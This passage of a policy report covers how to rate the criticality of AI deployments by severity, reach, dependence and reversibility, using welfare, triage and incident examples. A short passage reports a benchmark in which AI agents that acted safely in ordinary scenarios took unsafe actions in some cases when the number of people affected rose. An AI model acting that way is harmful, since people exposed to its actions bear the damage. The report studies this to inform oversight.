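Expert agreement is a third possible basis for the anchors, and Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study to establish it. A severity scale is partly a convention, like a speed limit, and a regulator can defend a convention more easily if many informed people helped to set it, although experts can agree and still be wrong.

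A rough equivalence is enough to decide which deployments get an inspection, but averaging severity levels needs a stronger justification. Saeri and colleagues report a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5 for dangerous AI capabilities and 3.44 for false information. Averaging the levels requires assuming that the step from Negligible to Minor is as large as the step from Severe to Catastrophic, which is hard to believe when the second step can mean hundreds of thousands more deaths. A gap of 0.05 therefore means very little. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds new safeguards, but the researchers warn that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks above or below 10%.

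#### The same loss for different people

Dollar anchors also don't account for who loses the money. Suppose C wrongly withholds $1,000 from one claimant. The Delphi scale rates that financial loss Negligible, though it may be her rent money. If C does the same to all 400,000 claimants, the total is $400 million and the rating rises to Severe, although the harm to each family is the same.

Severity in the narrow sense is better described by what happens to one person. The top level could be death or permanent total disability. The next could be lasting injury, wrongful imprisonment, or the loss of a home or livelihood, followed by harm that passes within weeks, and then annoyance. This scale still treats different harms, such as imprisonment and the loss of a limb, as equally severe. But it avoids rating many small losses as a disaster for one person, or rating an eviction as minor because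 little money was involved.

On this scale, B is at the top. C is probably one level below, because a family can lose its home if a payment is wrongly suspended. Some claimants might die if they can't pay for heating or medicine, and an assessor who finds that credible should put C at the top too. A would be at or near the bottom.

### Do violations of rights come in degrees?

Some lawyers object to rating severity at all when the harm is a violation of rights. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) describes a traditional view on which a right is either respected or violated. Risk assessors measure how likely and how bad an event is, while rights concern what people are owed. If C cuts off a claimant without a fair hearing, it has violated her right to one, and calling that violation "moderate" could suggest that the agency may carry on.

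Measuring only the damage would also miss some violations. If the claimant wasn't entitled to the money, she lost nothing she was owed, but the agency still denied her a hearing.

Malgieri and Santos accept that a focus on damage is too narrow, but they reject the all-or-nothing view. They argue that interference with rights runs along a spectrum, from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and that people can and should measure it. Their main reason is that European law already requires organisations to assess such effects in advance, and the EU's AI Act defines risk partly by the severity of harm. Malgieri and Santos argue that these assessments are meaningless without usable criteria. They also criticise existing methods, many of which explain severity with words like "gravity" and "intensity" that are no clearer.

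They also distinguish assessment before the event from judgment after it, which removes much of the conflict. A court hearing the claimant's case has to decide only whether the agency violated her rights, yes or no. A regulator with ten inspectors for 500 deployments has to decide which ones to visit first, before anyone has gone to court. If it refuses to rank the possible violations, it will still visit some deployments first, but for worse reasons, such as which agency is nearest.

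People who think every rights violation is wrong can still rank violations by severity. Secretly reading one letter and imprisoning someone without trial both violate rights, but hardly anyone thinks they are equally serious. A low severity rating can justify inspecting a system later than others, but it doesn't make a violation lawful or cancel the victim's claim to a remedy.

### What recorded incidents show

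The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of harm that AI has already done. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports from experts and members of the public. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents.

A language model reads the reports and rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* takes ten of the categories from CSET's work, which the Delphi study also used. The Initiative added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. One incident can count in several categories.

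In its tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of reported incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused intentionally. The share it attributes to systems that weren't capable or robust enough fell over the same period. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME* that the database received more reports in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024.

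There is less published evidence on severity itself. An older page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, *High Severity Multiple Categories*, reports that incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Another of its pages, *Harm Severity*, reports that only one incident was rated above Negligible for direct environmental damage. Neither finding shows that a typical failure is getting worse, because more people may be using AI or reporting what goes wrong.

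#### How reliable the ratings are

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of the ratings. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately rated ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a shared answer. Eight language models rated the same incidents.

The two reviewers' separate severity ratings had an agreement score of 0.31, usually labelled only "fair", where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models' ratings matched the reviewers' shared answer at least as well as the reviewers' separate ratings had matched each other. This suggests that a model can replace a human rater without making the ratings much worse, but also that the ratings weren't very reliable to begin with. The sample was only ten incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study.

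Even with better raters, the tracker would still measure the harm that happened, while criticality depends on the harm that could happen. If B tells a caller with a heart attack to rest and her husband calls an ambulance anyway, the physical harm may be rated Negligible, but the same advice could kill a caller who lives alone.

The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so it doesn't capture harm that builds up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. C could wrongly suspend thousands of payments without any one case reaching the news. An empty row for some harm may mean that AI can't cause it, that nobody reported it, or that it hasn't happened yet, so the database is better evidence that a harm is possible than that it isn't. Other evidence, such as workers' ratings of how much their decisions affect other people, can fill part of the gap.

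### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, shows that a product with hardly any market can still cause severe harm. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, installed eleven machines, according to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and at least three of them died as a result.

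The machine could treat patients directly with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to make X-rays. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if the target wasn't in place. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons. A software error made the machine miss part of a correction made within about eight seconds, so it fired with the wrong settings. The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose. Later estimates put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months after the treatment.

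On the military scale, this accident is Catastrophic. On the Delphi scale, one death is only Substantial, two levels from the top, because a fatal accident must kill at least a hundred people or so to rate higher. The Delphi scale has to separate a fatal accident from a global disaster. But a regulator who used it to choose which machines to inspect could easily rank the Therac-25 below a data breach that rated Severe for exposing two million email addresses.

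Past incidents would not have helped either. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with its machine over two years before the first overdose there, so the machine looked safe from its record. Anyone who asked what the strong beam could do to a patient would have seen the danger on the first day.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had a similar software error, but its independent hardware safeguards stopped the beam, so the error blew fuses instead of injuring patients. In the Therac-25, the company replaced some of those safeguards with software. An assessor who rated the Therac-20 by the harm it had done would have found nothing to justify the cost of keeping the hardware safeguards.

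## How many people are affected, and how many depend on the system

A severity rating describes what one failure does to one person. It doesn't cover how many people the failure reaches, which the United Nations principles call "scope", or how many would suffer if the system stopped. These two numbers can differ widely. Deployment C, the welfare system, can hurt 400,000 claimants by working badly, but hardly any of them would suffer if the agency switched it off.

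### Four groups of people

A failure can harm four groups of people. *Users* give the system inputs and receive its outputs. *Decision subjects*, such as C's claimants, may never use the system, but it makes or shapes a decision about them. *Bystanders* neither use the system nor are subject to its decisions, but a failure can still harm them. *Downstream dependants* rely on a service that someone else has built on the system, often without knowing that it involves AI.

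| Group | A: marketing copy | B: telephone triage | C: welfare payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Staff who write advertisements with it | Callers | A handful of officials |
| Decision subjects | Almost nobody | Callers, and patients whom someone else rings about | 400,000 claimants |
| Bystanders | Shoppers who believe a false advertisement | People who catch an infection from a caller whom B sent back to work | Claimants' children and landlords |
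| Downstream dependants | Clients of agencies that write with A | Patients of clinics that forward their night calls to B | Families whose free school meals depend on C's list of active claims |

User counts are popular because they are easy to get from the operator's login records. But if C has eight officials operating it and 400,000 claimants, a user count includes only the officials. Counting one child per claimant as well would raise the 400,000 to 800,000.

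The groups overlap, so adding them up without checking can count the same person more than once. Most of B's callers are both users and decision subjects, and someone who calls five times counts as one person.

The total also doesn't show how many people a single failure can reach. B takes 365,000 calls a year, close to C's 400,000 claimants. But a typical error by B affects one caller, while one wrong rule in C can stop payments to everyone it applies to on the same morning. B could also have a fault that affects many people, if a new version of its model missed the signs of heart attacks in women, but callers would encounter it one at a time, and someone might notice it within the first thousand calls. An assessor should therefore record the largest number of people that one credible failure could reach, as well as the number exposed over a year.

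Bystanders are the hardest to count, because a long enough chain of accidents connects any failure to almost anyone. As with severity, the count should include only people whom a credible failure would harm without a second, unrelated accident.

### What the legal thresholds count

European law has two well-known tests of how many people an AI product reaches, and neither of them would pick out C.

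The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Annex XIII lists what the European Commission must consider when it decides whether a model belongs in that class. One criterion, quoted in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Commission presumes that it does once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another criterion is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex gives no threshold.

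A florist and a hospital chain each count as one business user. C's agency might not appear in the count at all, since it downloaded an open-weight model and may never have registered with anyone.

In a study for the Commission's science service, Röttger and colleagues propose a better measure. Whoever makes a model available would report how many people send it more than a set number of requests each month, and the regulator would add up the reports for each model. The developer that supplies B's model sees only one customer, although thousands of people call the line, so the proposal also collects figures from firms that run their own interfaces to avoid a serious undercount. The researchers would exempt small services from reporting, but they define small by users rather than revenue, because even a small firm may serve many people.

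Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact with the model directly, not those who merely receive an automated decision, so C would add eight people to its model's total. Their reason is sensible, since almost every internet user encounters AI output somewhere, and a count that included them all would be useless for telling models apart. They treat deployment in critical settings such as healthcare as a separate idea of reach, which they leave aside.

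The other test comes from the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to those with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. ChatGPT met this test on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing risks to children, elections and users' wellbeing.

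The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and OpenAI's count of 159.1 million users covers only people who use its search function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Someone who asks ChatGPT about chest pain and gets an answer without a web search isn't necessarily counted. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is still open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, though OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks as a "related system".

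Thresholds like these are easy to check, and they suit harms that grow with the number of users, such as a slanted answer that millions of people read. But they don't account for how badly each user could be hurt. A few hundred people asking how much insulin to inject are in more danger than 45 million asking for recipes.

### Who is in the population

Two populations of the same size can differ in how well they cope with an error. If a payment is wrongly suspended, a claimant with savings might worry and have to make a phone call, while one without savings might lose her flat. C's claimants are mostly poor, because people claim when they need the money, so an assessor should expect more of them to be at risk of serious harm than in a random sample of 400,000 people.

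Assessors can easily count vulnerability twice. If they set C's severity by asking what happens to a claimant with no savings, raising the rating again because claimants have no savings would exaggerate the danger. It is cleaner to base severity on the harm to a vulnerable person and then estimate how many people are in that position.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) also separates these factors, to test whether AI agents notice them. It starts with 157 records of agents using tools such as email and file systems, and rewrites them to change one factor at a time. Some rewrites change the scale, for example from a single recipient to all employees. Others change how susceptible the target is, for example from an adult who knows technology well to a child, or how much else depends on the thing being changed, for example from one person's draft to a template that a whole company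 uses. Twenty models then choose the agent's next action.

In 14 of the 78 cases (about 18%) where a model had acted safely in the original scenario, it acted unsafely after the researchers changed the scale. The sample is small, but it suggests that operators shouldn't assume an agent that is careful with one customer's data will be as careful with everyone's.

Harm can also be harder to absorb when it is concentrated in one place or group. Suppose C wrongly suspends payments to 4,000 families, 1% of the total. If they are spread evenly over 400 towns, each town has ten of them, and relatives or a food bank might support most of them for a few weeks. If they all live in four towns, each has about 1,000, and the food banks run out.

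An average error rate can hide errors that are concentrated in one group. If 8,000 claimants belong to a minority whose names C handles badly, it could wrongly suspend 30% of them and only 0.4% of everyone else, and the overall rate would still be 1%. Concentrated errors are sometimes easier to spot because neighbours tell each other what happened, but that helps only if someone at the agency listens to them.

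### Can many small harms outweigh a few grave ones?

Suppose a regulator can do one more inspection this month. It could inspect B, where a wrong answer might kill one caller, or a popular service whose failure would waste ten minutes for each of ten million people. The wasted time adds up to about 190 years, more than two human lifetimes. Does that make the second failure worse?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that such totals can mislead. In his example, a technician named Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. The viewers' combined annoyance may be large, but no one person experiences all of it. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint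 nearly as serious as his.

Alastair Norcross had argued the opposite a year earlier in *Comparing Harms* (1997), on the grounds that we already trade lives for convenience. A higher speed limit saves millions of drivers a few minutes but causes some additional deaths. If no number of small benefits could outweigh a death, we would have to lower the limit on every road drastically, which few people want.

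Drivers share both the risk and the benefit of a higher speed limit, so each could reasonably accept the trade-off in advance, but Jones gets nothing from the broadcast. C looks more like the transmitter room, because the agency saves money while the claimants bear the errors. B is closer to the speed limit if the people who face its mistakes also get quick advice they'd otherwise wait hours for.

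Alex Voorhoeve defended a middle view in 2014, on which small harms count against a grave one only if they are serious enough in comparison with it, so enough lost limbs could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. This matches many people's intuitions. But if enough lost limbs outweigh a death, enough broken legs outweigh the limbs, and enough sprained ankles outweigh the legs, then continuing in this way seems to imply that enough headaches outweigh a death. Anyone who accepts each step but rejects that conclusion has to explain why the steps can't be combined.

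The dispute doesn't arise when many small effects combine into one large harm. Röttger and colleagues worry about chat assistants that frame political questions in a slanted way. Each conversation may barely change the user's mind. But if 50 million people use the assistant and it changes one vote in 500, that is 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The distorted result then harms the whole country. Röttger and colleagues don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think harms of this kind are almost certainly happening already.

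A regulator can't wait for philosophers to settle this, but it can count people separately at each level of severity so that a single total doesn't hide the disagreement. For C, the list might show 400,000 people who could go a week without money, a smaller number who could lose their homes, and a few who could die. People on both sides of the dispute can use that list, even if they would inspect different deployments first.

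### When harm comes from absence

The less time people can safely manage without a system, and the longer it takes to replace, the more they depend on it.

Shops can manage for weeks without Deployment A, so dependence on it is low no matter how many subscribe. Someone who calls Deployment B while having a heart attack has only minutes to get help. If B goes down, she will still get help in time if a recorded message sends her to the ambulance service, but she may not if the phone just rings.

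Dependence on a system can rise even if the software doesn't change. Suppose B's operator keeps 40 nurses on staff for the first year in case the system fails, then lets them go to save money. The nurses could have taken the calls during an outage, but without them an outage would leave 1,000 callers a day with nobody to talk to. Dependence on C is low, but it would rise if the agency started using C to approve new claims as well as suspend old ones, because a week's outage would then leave new applicants without income.

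### How regulators rate banks and essential services

Bank regulators needed a way to measure dependence after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued banks whose collapse would have caused others to fail. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, now scores large banks in five categories. The score is meant to reflect how much damage a bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely the bank is to fail. Assessing criticality requires the same separation of damage from likelihood.

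| Category | Typical indicator |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, including loans and other assets |
| Interconnectedness | What the bank owes to other financial firms, and they to it |
| Substitutability | The bank's share of payments, custody of securities and similar services |
| Complexity | Complicated derivatives and assets that are hard to value |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts in other countries |

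For each indicator, regulators divide a bank's amount by the total for a sample of the world's large banks and multiply by 10,000. They average the indicators within each category, then average the five category scores. A bank with 3% of the sample's size, 2% of its interconnectedness, 4% of its substitutability indicators and 1% of the other two categories would score (300 + 200 + 400 + 100 + 100) / 5 = 220. Any bank that scores 130 or more counts as globally important and must hold extra capital.

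Size is therefore only a fifth of the score. A medium-sized bank that processes a large share of a continent's payments can outrank a bigger one that mostly lends to households. But the Committee measures substitutability by market share, which is a rough proxy, since a firm with 60% of the market for printed mugs would still be very easy to replace.

The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 comes closer to what an AI assessor needs. It requires governments to identify organisations that provide essential services, in areas such as energy, health and drinking water, and whose disruption would have a significant effect. Governments have to consider:

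- how many users rely on the service
- how far other sectors depend on it
- how badly, and for how long, an incident could affect the economy, the environment, public safety or health
- the organisation's market share
- the area an incident could affect, including how isolated it is
- how much the organisation matters for keeping the service going, given the alternatives

The Directive has no formula for combining these criteria, so two governments could reach different answers about similar organisations. But this flexibility can be useful. B's bank-style score would be near zero, because 1,000 calls a day is a tiny share of any national market. If those calls come from a group of islands with no doctor on duty at night, a government would have good reason to take B seriously under the Directive's criteria for isolation and alternatives.

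### Free software and Log4j

Programmers have long had to find out which free software other people depend on, since it has no sales figures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a criticality score for this purpose. It combines several signals about a project:

Score = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))

Sᵢ is the project's value for a signal, such as the number of contributors. Tᵢ is the level at which more of that signal stops adding to the score, and αᵢ is the signal's weight. The score runs from 0 to 1. In the original settings, the numbers of contributors and dependents (other projects that use this one) had the largest weights, at 2 each. Most of the other signals measured activity, such as how often programmers changed the code.

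The logarithm keeps a few very large projects from pushing all the other scores close to zero. With the threshold for dependents at 500,000, a library with 50,000 dependents scores 0.82 on that signal and one with 500 scores 0.47, so a hundredfold difference in dependents less than doubles the score.

Log4j shows why such a score is useful. It is a free library that records what a Java program is doing. A small group of volunteers maintained it, and it earned no revenue. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed that an attacker could take over a server by getting Log4j to record a short piece of text, sometimes just by typing it into a login form. American officials estimated that the flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices. Many organisations didn't know they were using Log4j, because it came inside other software they had bought or downloaded.

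Log4j illustrates a weakness in the OpenSSF formula, which treats a large number of contributors as a sign of importance. A library with ten contributors scores about 0.17 lower than an otherwise identical one with 5,000. But a widely used library with only ten maintainers is a bigger worry, because fewer people are available to find and fix flaws. The score partly measures how active a project is rather than how much depends on it.

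The dependents signal was also crude. It originally counted how often a project's name appeared in the notes programmers write when they change code, because there was no complete record of who used what. There is no complete record of who uses AI deployments either, and there are no public notes to count.

### What the equivalents would be for AI

Financial regulators have done the most to work out what to count. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* in 2025. The report proposes indicators that authorities could collect from banks, insurers and other firms. Several would work in other sectors with little change, though each has a weakness.

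| What to find out | Possible indicator | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Use of outside suppliers | Share of firms' AI applications that third parties provide | Counts a tool for booking meeting rooms the same as one for detecting fraud |
| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that rely on one supplier or closely connected suppliers | Can miss the supplier's own suppliers |
| Importance to the system | Number of major institutions whose critical operations use outside AI | Depends on what each institution calls critical |
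| Substitutability | Cost and performance of competing AI services | A rival that is just as good may still take months to install |
| Shared models | Number of institutions that use each popular model | The same model may do trivial work in one firm and vital work in another |

Most regulators don't have this information yet. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none collected it more often. Only a few tried to assess how critical the AI services were, usually by asking the firms. The Board found little evidence that anyone was examining in depth whether the services could be replaced.

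A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the Board cites, found that third parties implemented 33% of AI uses in British financial services, up from 17% in 2022. Reliance on suppliers was clearly growing, but these percentages don't show what would stop working if a supplier failed. The Board's impression was that financial firms still made limited use of generative AI in critical functions.

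An outage can reveal dependence that a survey misses. The Board mentions a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. Some investors had apparently come to rely on ChatGPT without any regulator having recorded it. A change in trading volume isn't itself harmful, but hospitals and welfare agencies could use the same method. When a model goes down, they could check which queues grow, which staff start working by hand and which tasks don't get done.

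Open-weight models complicate the count. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms can store these models on their own machines and so depend less on any one provider. C would keep running if its developer went bankrupt. But this also means that no supplier has a list of who uses the model, so if someone discovers a dangerous flaw in it, nobody can notify the agency. The lack of such a list was a large part of the problem with the Log4j vulnerability.

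### One cause, many failures

Suppose 1,000 towns each have a triage line like B, and each line has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001, or one a year.

If the lines fail independently, about 37% of years have no failure, another 37% have exactly one, and ten failures in the same year would happen less than once in a million years. When a line fails, its neighbours can probably take the calls.

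Now suppose all 1,000 lines run on one model, and only a fault in that model can stop them. Each line still has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, so the expected number of failures is still one a year. But in 999 years out of 1,000 no line fails, and in the other all 1,000 fail together. A million callers a day then have no line to ring, and no neighbouring town can help.

A single failure can reach at most 1,000 callers a day in the first case and a million in the second. Neither an average nor a separate rating of each line shows this difference.

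The CrowdStrike outage disrupted many services at once because they depended on the same software. CrowdStrike sells software that protects computers from attack, and on 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a faulty configuration update. The update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which cites estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

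Microsoft said at the time that the CrowdStrike failure affected less than 1% of Windows machines. It still did a lot of damage because CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that others depend on, and because the machines crashed within hours of one another. A hospital's technicians can handle the unrelated crashes that happen every day, but they couldn't quickly fix hundreds of machines at once, many of which they had to repair by hand. CrowdStrike's software was also a safeguard, which is another reason to rate safeguards by the damage their own failure could do.

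AI deployments can fail together in several ways. An outage at the company that hosts a model stops every deployment that calls it. A bad update changes all of those deployments on the same day. An error the model has learned, such as a wrong drug dose, is in every copy and causes the same mistake wherever someone asks the same question. Running an open-weight model on local machines protects against outages at the host and forced updates, but not against learned errors. The Financial Stability Board also worries that firms using similar models might all buy or sell at once, even if every model is working as intended. It says there is little evidence so far that this has affected markets.

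Shared causes also weaken backups. Suppose B and a backup line are each out of service 0.1% of the time. If their outages are unrelated, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each line's downtime comes from something they share, such as a hosted model, they are down together for about 53 minutes a year, or 100 times as long. The operator may believe the backup is safe because it comes from a different company. To find out how much callers depend on B, an assessor has to ask both companies which model they use and who hosts it.

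## Whether harm can be undone, and how quickly

Two failures can hurt people equally badly on the first day and still look very different a month later, because someone has put one right and nobody can put the other right. An assessor can judge reversibility by asking:

- Can the people harmed get back to the position they were in before?
- What would that cost them in money, time and effort?
- Can they get back before the first harm causes further harm?

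If Deployment C, the welfare system, wrongly suspends a claimant's payment, the agency can later pay what it owes her, though she might have to spend three afternoons on the phone and search for old bank statements to get it. Whether the money arrives before her landlord evicts her depends on how fast the agency works, which nobody can learn by studying the software.

### Undoing the action and undoing the harm

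An official can undo C's mistake in the software in a second by changing the claimant's status from "suspended" back to "active". This is technical reversal, which returns a system to an earlier state. Practical reversal means returning the people affected to a position equivalent to the one they were in before, which is harder once they have read something, believed it or acted on it.

Shang and colleagues, who also vary reversibility in their tests of AI agents, contrast a soft-deleted file with confidential information that an agent has exposed on a public page. The user can recover the file from a recycle bin. The owner of the information can take the page down just as quickly, but can't make readers forget what they read or find everyone who saved a copy.

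Compensating someone for a harm doesn't always undo it. If Deployment C withholds $500, paying the $500 later undoes the harm, provided the payment comes soon enough. A patient who loses a leg may badly need the money a court awards her, but it won't restore her leg. Generous insurance therefore doesn't make the errors of Deployment B, the triage line, reversible.

### The deadline for correction

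Harm becomes final when correcting the error would no longer return the person to an equivalent position. People can avoid final harm only if

time to detect the failure + time to correct it < time until the harm is final

where the correction time starts at detection and the other two times start at the failure itself.

Suppose B tells a caller with a heart attack to rest, and a nurse reviews the recording ten hours later. Heart muscle starts to die within about 20 to 40 minutes of losing its blood supply. The nurse may catch the error and prevent the next one, but her review comes too late to stop the irreversible damage to this caller's heart.

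C's deadlines vary by claimant. Suppose a claimant notices the missing payment after 3 days and the agency takes 21 days to fix it, a total of 24 days. If the agency hired more staff, it could cut the 21 days to 7, for a total of 10.

| Claimant | Time until serious harm is final | Correction after 24 days | Correction after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has savings | 60 days | In time | In time |
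| Already behind on rent | 14 days | Too late | In time |
| Needs the money for medicine | 4 days | Too late | Too late |

An average correction time would obscure the case of the person who needs medicine. Faster appeals can't help her, because 3 of her 4 days pass before she notices that the payment has stopped. But if the agency wrote to her two weeks before suspending the payment, she could object while still receiving the money.

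Quick appeals are a safeguard, so promising them shouldn't lower a deployment's criticality rating. How long claimants have before the harm can't be undone is a better basis for the rating, because that depends mostly on their circumstances.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it couldn't stop a faulty program quickly enough. The program was ordinary trading software, not AI, and most of the direct loss fell on the firm. The case is useful for studying timing because the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events almost minute by minute.

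According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's trading program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The program still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of the program's eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, certain orders triggered the old function on the eighth server, and it kept buying and selling because it no longer received the signal to stop. From 212 of these orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

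Knight could have detected the problem before the market opened at 9:30 and the harm began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the program. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. When the market opened, senior staff noticed a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the software didn't stop trading when the account went over that limit.

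Staff tried to fix the problem while the program was still trading, but made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders then began to set off the old function on those servers too.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. This is a rough estimate, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. When a failure keeps repeating, stopping it even a minute sooner prevents some harm, even if the harm already done can't be undone.

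Knight couldn't hand the shares back, since other people had sold them in good faith. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. The SEC found that Knight's trades had moved prices, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones. Fully compensating the investors who got worse prices would have meant taking money from those who got better ones, who had done nothing wrong. The $12 million penalty Knight agreed to pay (SEC, 2013) was a punishment for poor controls rather than a refund to those investors.

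### Reversibility in Canadian and European rules

Canada's federal government uses reversibility to help decide how closely officials must supervise automated decisions. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, and divides them into four impact levels. The 2023 version describes the levels as follows:

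| Level | Likely impact | What the impacts will often be |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | "reversible and brief" |
| II | Moderate | "likely reversible and short-term" |
| III | High | "difficult to reverse" and "ongoing" |
| IV | Very high | "irreversible and perpetual" |

The system may decide without a person's direct involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. An official who thought only about C's payments might choose Level II because the agency can restart them. An official who thought about evictions might choose Level III, which would require a caseworker to decide each case.

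How long a harm lasts often doesn't indicate whether it can be undone, although the wording assumes it does. A wrongful night in a police cell is brief but can't be undone. An overcharge of $2 a month can last for ten years and still be fully corrected by a refund with interest. Neither case fits any of the four descriptions.

The Government of Canada amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire that assigns the levels, still considers duration and reversibility. An older edition gave them more prominence, naming them as the criteria that distinguish the levels. The newer edition adds the setting and the risk from the data. It also refers to the reversibility "of the decision", whereas the Directive's levels concern impacts.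 The Directive's wording is the better guide here, because an agency can reverse almost any decision on paper, even if the impacts remain.

Before the European Commission adds a use to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Article 7(2) requires it to consider, among other things, whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" with the technical means available. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights can never count as easily reversible. The Commission's 2021 draft applied this rule only to health and safety.

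The Commission can add a use only if it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so under the exception nearly every candidate will fail the test of easy reversal. The criterion is therefore of little use for ranking candidates, but it does mean that nobody can dismiss the danger of a system like C by pointing out that the agency can restart the payments. Canada's levels distinguish more cases but depend on officials correctly predicting what people will recover from.

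### Why it pays to keep a way back

An irreversible choice has a further disadvantage, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They imagined a government deciding whether to develop a natural area. The government can preserve the area now and develop it later, but it can't restore a wilderness after building on it. If it will know more about the area's value next year, preserving the area this year has an extra benefit, because the government can still act on what it learns.

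The argument also applies to C. Suppose the welfare agency wants to replace its caseworkers with C and couldn't hire them back within two years. Switching now would gain $4 million in the first year, after subtracting the harm to claimants. In the second year it would gain $20 million if C works well and lose $16 million if C works badly, which are equally likely. If the agency waits, it can run C alongside the caseworkers for a year, without acting on its output, to find out whether C works well.

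| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 if C works well | Year 2 if C works badly | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch now | $4 million | $20 million | −$16 million | $6 million |
| Wait a year, then switch whatever the trial shows | 0 | $20 million | −$16 million | $2 million |
| Wait a year, then switch only if C works well | 0 | $20 million | 0 | $10 million |

Waiting a year is worth $10 million if the agency acts on the trial's results. If the agency didn't account for what it would learn, it would expect to gain $6 million by switching now and only $2 million by switching a year later, so it would switch now. Economists call the $8 million difference between the two values of waiting, $10 million and $2 million, the *quasi-option value* of keeping the choice open. Switching now would be worthwhile only if the first year's gain were more than $8 million.

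Suppose the agency could rehire its caseworkers right after the first year at no cost. Switching now would then be worth $14 million, more than waiting, because the agency would collect the first $4 million and still avoid the bad second year. If rehiring cost $6 million, switching now would be worth $11 million, still more than waiting. If it cost $8 million, the two plans would be worth the same. Being able to reverse a deployment is therefore valuable even when reversing it costs money, and a reversible deployment can reasonably go ahead on weaker evidence than an irreversible one.

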